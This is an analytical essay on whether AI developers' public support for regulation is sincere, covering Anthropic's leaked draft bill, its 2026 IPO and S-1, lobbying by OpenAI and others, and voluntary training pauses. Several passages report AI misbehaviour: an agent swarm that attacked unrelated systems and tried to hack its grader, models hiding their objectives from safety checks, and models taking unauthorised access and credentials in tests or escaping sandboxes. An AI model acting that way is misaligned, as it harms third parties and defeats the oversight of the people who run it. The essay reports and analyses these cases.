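Anthropic may have included preemption of state law in its draft to win over members of Congress who would not vote for an AI law without it. Bargaining doesn't explain the rest of the draft well, though, because negotiators who want strong rules usually open by asking for more than they expect to get. The draft was weaker on evaluators and blocking than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of opposite parties had already introduced. But the public doesn't know which offices received the draft, and some of them may have thought even the FRONTIER Act too strict.

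Poor internal control better explains the breadth of the preemption clause. Amodei had not read the clause, which conflicted with Anthropic's own framework, and the company quickly disowned it. The retreat proves little by itself, because any company might disown an embarrassing text once it leaks. But Anthropic's earlier conduct supports the same explanation. In 2025 it lobbied in Washington against the proposed ten-year freeze on state laws, and Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported that this had angered White House staff working on AI. That private lobbying matched what Amodei was saying in public.

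The court procedure looks more like a true preference. Cimino defended the principle of court review in October, and Amodei did so in December. Anthropic kept defending the procedure even though giving it up would have pleased the company's critics.

The reason for this preference is still unclear. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious administration that had already targeted it. Mowshowitz agrees that the government might abuse a power to block models, and notes that its earlier action against Anthropic's Fable 5 was improvised. A firm committed to safety could share this fear. But if it also thought that a catastrophe might be close, it would surely want the court to consider the danger of leaving a model in use. The draft has no such provision, which counts against Anthropic.

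### OpenAI and the European Union's AI Act

The best-known gap between OpenAI's private and public positions dates from 2022. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The high-risk label would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI also objected to a proposed amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output people might mistake for human work.

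The version of the Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. OpenAI said officials had asked for its views and that the Act had changed substantially since then.

TIME compared these documents with Altman's public calls for regulation, including his May 2023 request for licensing. The private and public positions do differ, but the private paper came eight months before that request, and ChatGPT was released in between. Someone could consistently believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that later models would need a licence.

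Altman's public statements the same month are more damaging. Eight days after his Senate testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the remark within days. He was therefore asking for a licensing law that did not exist while resisting a law that was close to passing.

By 2026 OpenAI was openly asking for much of what would suit it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework, published eight days before Anthropic's, specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors the regime would depend on. Stating such priorities in public leaves a company with less to hide in private, but it doesn't make them any safer.

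### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google and Microsoft made much the same case to EU officials as OpenAI did. According to TIME, both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written in the Financial Times in 2020 that AI needed regulation, but his statement was general enough to fit almost any private request.

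Microsoft's public and private positions have since differed more widely. Its president endorsed licensing before the Senate in 2023, and two years later, according to the Financial Times, its lobbyists were urging senators to freeze state AI laws for ten years. Supporting a federal licence is compatible with opposing state laws, but the freeze would have removed the state laws without creating the licence.

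Meta has the smallest gap between its public and private positions. It has opposed strict rules in letters, public statements and election spending, and reports suggest it has lobbied against them in private too. This makes Meta predictable, but consistent opposition is not a sign of commitment to safety. Only a company that has publicly asked for strict rules can show a gap, so counting gaps would penalise the companies that have asked for the most ambitious rules.

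### Whose requests come to light

Outsiders see an uneven sample of what developers ask for in private. The European Commission must answer requests for documents, which is how TIME got OpenAI's paper. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so only a leak or a voluntary release could have made Anthropic's draft public. The same congressional offices may hold similar drafts from other developers.

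Companies that put detailed proposals in writing are also more exposed than those that make their case by telephone or through a trade association. A developer that only wants a bill to fail may never need to draft anything. People are also more likely to leak a document that will embarrass its author. Anthropic's weak draft bill provoked days of criticism, but a similar draft from Meta would hardly have been news.

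Anthropic's leaked draft is evidence about Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the company is less candid than its rivals, whose drafts did not leak and whose private requests remain mostly unknown.

### What lobbying disclosures leave out

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to file a report every quarter. The report lists the total spent, the names of the lobbyists, the issues or bills they worked on, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Outsiders can tell from these reports when a company became active on an issue and roughly how much effort it made.

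A company doesn't have to disclose in the reports whether it supported or opposed a bill, which members or staff it met, or what text it gave them. Anthropic's report for the period when it shared the draft could truthfully mention AI legislation without revealing that the draft existed. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying generally don't have to register as lobbyists, so the reports may not name a chief executive who calls senators. Separate state rules cover contacts with state officials.

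More records would help settle what happened in September. The emails between Anthropic and the congressional offices would show whether the offices had asked for a complete bill and for broad preemption. Earlier drafts and the drafters' instructions would show whether the evaluator standards were never included or someone removed them. The revised text would also help, especially if Anthropic gave the same version to lawmakers and the public.

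To compare the developers fairly, outsiders would also need the comments and amendments that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and their trade associations sent to the same offices on the FRONTIER Act and rival bills. Any developer could publish its own without waiting for the law to require it. A company could promise, for example, to release all legislative text within 30 days of sharing it. The promise would be most informative if the company made it before knowing which drafts would be embarrassing.

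## Was the support voiced around the 2026 share offerings aimed at investors?

In the autumn of 2026, while congressional offices were reading Anthropic's draft bill, investors were deciding what to pay for its shares. Anthropic set the price at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). When it announced the closing two days later, buyers had taken 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic itself sold about 1.1 billion of them and received $91.6 billion before fees. Each extra 1% on the price was worth more than $900 million to the company, so it had an ample motive to tell investors what they wanted to hear.

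The investor hypothesis is that a developer voices support for regulation because it expects the statement to raise its share price or make capital easier to get, and that it would otherwise have said less. Investors could like the statement without the hypothesis being true.

Support for regulation could raise a company's share price. Warnings about AI may persuade investors that the technology is powerful and therefore valuable. Such warnings may also make the company look careful, and so less likely to have a ruinous accident. Investors may expect the rules to hold back competitors. But the same statements could lower the price if investors think the company will slow down and earn less.

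### What each explanation predicts

The developer may be voicing support for regulation because it is sincerely committed to safety, or because everyone expects it to address an alarming event, rather than to appeal to investors.

| | Aimed at investors | Sincere commitment | Reaction to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Support begins or grows as the sale approaches | Support is years old and doesn't depend on the sale | Support grows soon after an incident |
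| Wording | Stresses the technology's power and promises little that would reduce profit | Accepts some costs that investors would dislike | Concentrates on what went wrong |
| Prospectus | Presents the support as good for shareholders | Repeats the commitments, including costly ones | Describes the incident and the response |
| After the sale | Support weakens | Support continues or becomes more costly | Support fades until the next incident |

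The last row is less decisive than it looks, because a listed company still has reason to please investors after its first share sale. It may want to sell more shares later, and its staff usually own some.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A sincere chief executive can choose a convenient week to publish, and an incident can prompt someone who was already worried to speak up.

### From the confidential filing to the second essay

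| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft S-1; OpenAI also files in June |
| 5 June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause frontier AI |
| July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for ways to slow AI if necessary |
| 26 August | The evaluation group METR publishes its investigation of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
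| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay on pacing; Altman endorses the idea and rules out a 2026 listing |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
| 19 November | Trading in Anthropic's shares begins |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay |

Judged by timing, the June statement is the best evidence that the support was aimed at investors. Anthropic announced its confidential filing four days before writing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported the proposal together with the company's new $965 billion valuation. But the proposal gave investors little reason to worry or to reward the company. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to coordinate and thought that a pause by only one of them would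 accomplish much less.

Anthropic's general support for regulation long predates its plans to sell shares in 2026. Amodei asked the Senate for testing and auditing in 2023, and the company endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. A month later, well before the filing, Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

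But the call to slow the growth of capabilities was new, and Amodei explained in the September essay why he had changed his mind. He had seen little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He wrote that since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

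His other reason was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them. METR published its investigation 17 days before the essay. The incident is a good explanation for the essay's urgency, but Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing down almost three months before METR's report.

Competition is another explanation. 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, described how quickly businesses were adopting GPT-6 Astra. By one measure it had about 13% of corporate AI spending, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, and some investors were reassessing Anthropic's lead. A developer whose main rival is pulling ahead would gain if everyone slowed down. But by that reasoning OpenAI should have been the least willing to agree, and Altman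 endorsed the idea within hours, although doing so committed him to very little.

Anthropic spent nearly six months preparing its IPO, so almost anything Amodei published in the second half of the year would have come shortly before it. Comparing the four companies whose leaders spoke on 12 September is more informative. Anthropic was about to sell shares, OpenAI was postponing its sale, SpaceX had completed one in June, and Google's parent has been public for decades. An approaching sale could have prompted Amodei's essay, but it cannot explain why the others agreed. They may have had different reasons, though, and they were responding to Amodei.

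### Whom was the essay written for?

Parts of the September essay could have pleased investors. Amodei begins with what AI might achieve, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He later warns that, in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An investor who sees danger as a sign of power might pay more for the company after reading that. Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that pacing does not mean halting training.

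But these reassurances would suit other readers too. In the same sentence that mentions commercial advantage, Amodei says that pacing would preserve the United States' lead in AI, which concerns policymakers more than investors.

The first of the plan's three steps, embedded evaluators, was the only one Anthropic promised to take without waiting for others. That promise was awkward before a share sale, because the evaluators might report something that lowered the price. The other two steps, limits on the rate of progress in democracies and then worldwide, depended on rivals and governments. A firm worried about investors would have avoided promising to take those steps alone, but so would a firm committed to safety that feared a less careful competitor. The wording therefore does little to distinguish between the two.

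Reports of what investors wanted are better evidence. A week after the essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. It might also delay the IPO until after the November elections. 凤凰网 added that people inside Anthropic were debating how to balance spending on new models against improving profits, and that the company was still assessing the next model's safety. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*, wrote that Anthropic had to show investors that Claude was still competitive while showing everyone else that it was willing to go slower than it could.

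Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before trading began, though this may not be the model the sources meant. If investors wanted better models and earlier profits, an essay calling for slower progress was an unlikely way to attract them.

Anthropic also had a more direct way to reach investors. In August, Gizmodo covered reports that the company was meeting potential investors in San Francisco and planned to list the public backlash against AI among the risks in its prospectus. If the reports were right, Anthropic was warning investors about AI's unpopularity weeks before the essay.

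### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the best source on how the company wanted investors to see its views on safety, because investors can sue over false statements in it. On the cover, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. It calls this structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety. The structure may appeal to some investors, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted in June that others might discount the shares because of it.

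The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The average prospectus in Hanley and Hoberg's sample had about 6,000 words on risks. Chakravorti objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic wrote at length about dangers to investors but little about dangers to everyone else. The form partly requires this focus on investors, since risk factors are meant for people who may buy the shares.

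Anthropic did warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out several more specific warnings:

- Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research.
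- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment may decline.
- The insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

Mills also reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. These details are more informative than a general warning, but Anthropic had already written publicly about incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and Amodei linked to that account in his essay. Anthropic therefore gave up little by repeating them to investors.

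The passage on politics is the most relevant to whether the support was aimed at investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company said officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions. It also said it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue doing so.

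This risk was real, though lawyers have reason to list every risk. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. In June, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, a cloud analyst told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." The Pentagon dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of Claude, so we can't attribute all of this to its support for regulation. Still, if Anthropic had thought its advocacy was pleasing investors, it probably wouldn't have told them that the advocacy might cost them money and would continue anyway.

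### How the S-1 differs from the essay

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) was much less impressed by the warnings. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and downplayed both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

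Mills, by contrast, called the filing "unusually candid". The two disagree partly because Mills compared Anthropic with other companies selling shares, none of which had written about threats to humanity in this way, while Mowshowitz compared the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and "could pose" is a mild way to describe those odds.

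| Matter | September essay | S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A swarm might take over the internet within 6–12 months | AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks |
| AI that improves AI | To be pursued "very carefully, if at all" | Central to the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised unilaterally | Promised unilaterally |
| Slower growth in capabilities | Necessary, but requires coordination | Only if the whole industry does it |
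| Safety and competition | Companies can compete on safety | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |

Amodei's September essay and the S-1 are consistent on pacing, since neither contains a promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's S-1 differ most on AI that improves AI. Amodei named it in the essay as his first reason for slowing down. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making it the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI.

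The best reply is that the essay and the S-1 can both be true. If rivals are racing towards self-improving AI, a company that stays out may well lose, which is why Amodei wants limits that bind everyone. A company must also tell investors what could ruin it. But the essay's readers would not have guessed how much Anthropic's plans depended on self-improving AI, and investors could have read the S-1 without realising that Amodei was unsure whether anyone should build it.

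Mowshowitz's criticism is damaging to Anthropic, but it also counts against the hypothesis that the company's support for regulation was aimed at investors. If Anthropic downplayed costly safety choices when it wrote for investors, it presumably believed that investors dislike them. It would then have expected the essay to hurt its share price, or at best to do little for it. The criticism better supports the charge that Anthropic emphasises caution to the public and ambition to its shareholders.

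### What share prices can show

World markets dipped on the Monday after the September essay, but that is almost no evidence of whether the essay helped Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time. Chip makers and data centre companies lose sales if developers train fewer models, so their shares could fall even if pacing made Anthropic more valuable.

Investors later showed strong demand for Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, described a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later the company priced 980 million at $83. Investors had had three weeks to read about existential risk and political backlash, and evidently were not put off. They may have liked the company's caution, ignored it, or disliked it but cared more about revenue, which Mowshowitz says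 grew 45% in the third quarter.

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on their first day. That is close to the average of about 21% that Boone and colleagues found for earlier IPOs. If the essay was meant to make investors more certain of the company's value, so that the company could charge them more, there is no sign that it worked unusually well.

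Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). Amodei's second essay came out between the low point and the recovery and may have encouraged investors, though bad news about OpenAI's revenue could also have lifted Anthropic's shares.

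Even without other news, one essay's effect would be very hard to detect. Suppose it added 2% to the company's value, or $35 billion on a valuation of $1.75 trillion. If the shares typically move 5% up or down in a day, nobody could distinguish the 2% from ordinary movement. Averaging over many similar essays would help, but Anthropic has published one since it listed, and it would take about 25 to reduce the random error in the average to 1% (5% divided by the square root of 25), half the size of the effect.

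A price move would not reveal Amodei's motive either. The hypothesis is about how he expected investors to react to an essay, and they might welcome one he expected them to dislike.

### Should Anthropic have waited?

Karpf's objection was that a truly worried Amodei would have delayed the offering.

Anthropic could have afforded to delay its share offering. By Mowshowitz's estimate, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. If having the $91.6 billion six months earlier was worth 5% of that sum, a six-month delay would have cost the company about $4.6 billion. Accepting that cost would have been a fairly strong signal of commitment to safety.

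However, a firm committed to safety might not have delayed its share sale either. Postponing a sale doesn't make any model safer, and a company with $131 billion in the bank could have kept training models in the meantime. Karpf's objection is stronger if we consider what the money is for. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and much of it will go towards more capable models. Amodei would presumably reply that if Anthropic stopped growing, a less careful company would take its place. That argument is consistent with everything he has written, but it would also justify almost any amount of growth.

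OpenAI did postpone its offering, and Altman gave safety work as one of his reasons. By Karpf's test, Altman looks more worried than Amodei, which doesn't fit the two companies' records on SB 1047 and the Massachusetts bill. A company can also have financial reasons to wait. Astra was winning customers quickly, so OpenAI could hope for a better price in 2027, when its offering was expected, according to a late October report by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Postponing a sale costs a firm much less if it expects its value to rise.

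A better reason to worry about the IPO is that it may affect Anthropic's later decisions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and asks whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has some protection from shareholder pressure. Its co-founders control 50.1% of the general voting power through a special share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warned investors they may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

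Giving investors so little control probably lowered the price they would pay, so a company that cared only about the price would not have done it. But founders of technology companies often keep control because they like having it. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the arrangement protects Anthropic's safety commitments only as long as its founders and staff hold to them.

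Existing shareholders also sold only about 24 million of the 1.127 billion shares, or 2%, so they had little to gain immediately from talking up the price.

### After the sale

The second essay came ten days after the sale closed. Amodei's list of what a federal law should contain was as demanding as his September proposals, and he was clearer about letting states go further. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. The investor hypothesis predicts weaker support once the money has been raised, so this is some of the best evidence against the simple version of it, although a few weeks is too short to show that the support will last. The quiet period may also explain part of the gap between the essays.

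Amodei would probably have called for slower progress even without an IPO, but the prospect of one may have limited what he promised. Before the sale, Anthropic committed on its own to only one part of the pacing plan, embedded evaluators, who would cost it little revenue unless they found a problem. Investors might have disliked the training delay more, but Anthropic disclosed it only after they had paid for their shares.

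If Anthropic decided after 20 November to delay training, it accepted the delay for safety when it already had new shareholders to answer to, as a committed firm would. If it had decided by 18 November, it sold $91.6 billion of shares to people who did not know that its next model would be late, and they could reasonably ask whether the six-week delay was important enough to disclose in the prospectus.

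## What have the developers given up voluntarily, and did they keep their promises?

The training delay was one of several sacrifices that developers announced in 2026 though no law required them. How far each one is evidence of a commitment to safety depends on how much the company gave up, who can check it, how easily the company can reverse it, and whether a firm without that commitment would have done the same.

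| Voluntary act | Likely cost | Who can check | Reversible? | Would an uncommitted firm do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals | Staff and embedded evaluators | Yes, but it cannot recover the weeks already lost | Perhaps, if the run wasn't ready |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new models | Lost sales | Anyone can see the pause, but not the reason for it | At any time | Often, to avoid blame for misuse |
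| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | Slightly slower research | Staff and embedded evaluators | At any time | Probably, if testing takes that long anyway |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Little money, but a risk of exposure | The evaluators | Yes, unless a contract prevents it | Not if it had much to hide |
| OpenAI stops training its latest models for four weeks | Part of its lead over rivals | Staff | Training has resumed | Probably, after such incidents |
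| OpenAI publishes its loss data | Rivals learn how fast it is improving | Outsiders can analyse the data but not reproduce it | No | Perhaps, to impress investors |

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

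Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The decision is therefore better evidence of commitment, because even an uncommitted firm would be under pressure to stop after an incident.

The cost is harder to judge. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the loss depends on how much later the finished model comes out. Suppose the model would bring in an extra $500 million a week. Anthropic would lose $3 billion if the release slipped by six weeks, but only $500 million if engineers used the pause to prepare the later stages of training and the release slipped by one week.

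Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That is a gain of around $100 billion for a company worth about $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic expected this reaction, it would have been happy to announce the delay even if it were not committed to safety. But Nolan also describes rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, which may have excited investors more than the delay did.

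In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. That is a good argument against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay, but a weaker one against the idea that it had several reasons to wait and announced the most flattering, since few employees would risk their jobs to expose that. A training schedule from before the decision would help settle the question, and the embedded evaluators could ask to see it.

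### How much time does it buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research, so researchers can presumably keep improving their methods and start the delayed run with a better design.

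Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

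These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result is useful for checking the arithmetic but not the forecasting model's assumptions.

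A measure that gives the world little extra time can still be a strong signal, as schooling was in Spence's example. Better protection for the weights could also prevent a theft, a benefit that a forecast of when capabilities arrive doesn't capture.

### The 14-day wait and the release pause

The offered wait of 14 days is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei thinks the law should require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If Claude reached a critical level of capability after six more generations, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days.

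A firm that was committed to safety but feared its rivals might well accept a short wait alone and ask for a longer one that bound everybody. But an uncommitted firm could accept 14 days too. Developers normally test a new model before staff rely on it, so some of the wait may add no delay. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and which research is aimed at capabilities rather than safety. The wait would be stronger evidence of commitment if Anthropic kept to it while a competitor was ahead. Lifland, who wants much stronger measures, calls the commitment non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique.

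Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. This pause is separate from the pretraining delay, although some news coverage confused the two. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the essay, so its customers already had a recent model. A firm with no commitment to safety might also hold back a model that criminals could easily misuse, since the first serious attack would bring lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators.

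Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders from the teams that build models. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this is probably a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait. But some of this work protects the company's own property, and outsiders will struggle to tell if the staff gradually return to their previous work.

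### The evaluators

CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the outside organisations that now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. This access makes Anthropic's other promises easier to check, because an evaluator who can read internal messages and attend meetings could find out whether researchers used a new model on its third day, or whether January's training run started before the security work was finished.

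How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluators may publish without Anthropic's permission and on whether the company can dismiss them. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic and helps clients adopt Claude, so it has more to lose by offending the company than a non-profit like METR does. A firm that was not committed to safety would find it much harder to accept a multi-year contract guaranteeing evaluators the right to publish than to give them access it could withdraw.

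### OpenAI's pauses and its loss data

OpenAI paused some of its work before Anthropic's November delay. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution, preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later.

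OpenAI halted training of its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. In one case, agents looking for Department of Education data had found developer keys, although they gathered only public information. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives a more specific cause, reporting that an internal model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

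OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It kept its promise in the sense that it added safeguards before restarting, but it alone judged whether they were good enough. Outsiders could assess that judgement if OpenAI published a full safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

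Four weeks without training its best models must have been expensive. But a firm that cared only about profit might also have stopped after its agents had probed government websites, because another incident during the investigation could have cost it far more. Anthropic's summer pauses are weaker evidence of a commitment to safety for the same reason. Mills and Sabin report that after three incidents of its own, Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

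OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November, a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

This disclosure makes Altman's promise of slower progress somewhat easier to check. If OpenAI keeps publishing its figures, outsiders can see whether the rate of improvement falls, though not what the rate would have been without the promise. The company measured loss on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. The figures may also help rivals judge how hard they must work to keep up. But a record of accelerating progress appeals to investors, and OpenAI expects to sell shares in 2027.

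In OpenAI's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. No such system exists yet, so OpenAI gives up nothing today by supporting these limits.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Models from Google and Meta also escaped internal testing environments during the summer, according to CyberScoop. Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced training pauses like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Hassabis and Musk endorsed pacing in September without announcing any delay of their own.

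Google, xAI and Meta could each have slowed down without saying so. But a company that had paused would normally want the credit, unless announcing the pause would draw attention to an incident it wanted to keep quiet. So I treat their silence as weak evidence that they gave up little. It counts more against Google and xAI than against Meta, whose leaders never said they agreed with pacing.

### The Pentagon dispute

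Anthropic's most expensive stand in 2026 was over the Pentagon's use of Claude, not regulation. In July 2025 it had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline in late February 2026. He threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the government normally does to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic still refused, and the government carried out both threats. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

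Anthropic chose the training delay itself, but the government imposed this penalty after Anthropic refused. As with Claude's delayed launch, the loss Anthropic expected matters more than the loss it eventually suffered. It could foresee both losing the contract, which was plainly at stake, and receiving the supply-chain label, which Hegseth had named in advance. It could not know whether he was bluffing or how the courts would rule. If it thought there was a one-in-four chance of a penalty that would cost $4 billion, it accepted an expected loss of $1 billion on top of the contract.

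Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and giving in would have upset many of Anthropic's employees. But few companies would provoke their own government for app downloads. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices to keep those two limits. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would give up a lead in capabilities, a different and arguably harder sacrifice for a developer.

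Not every later clash with the government should count as something Anthropic gave up voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recalls that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, but it then restricted OpenAI's as well. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

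### Did companies keep their 2023 commitments?

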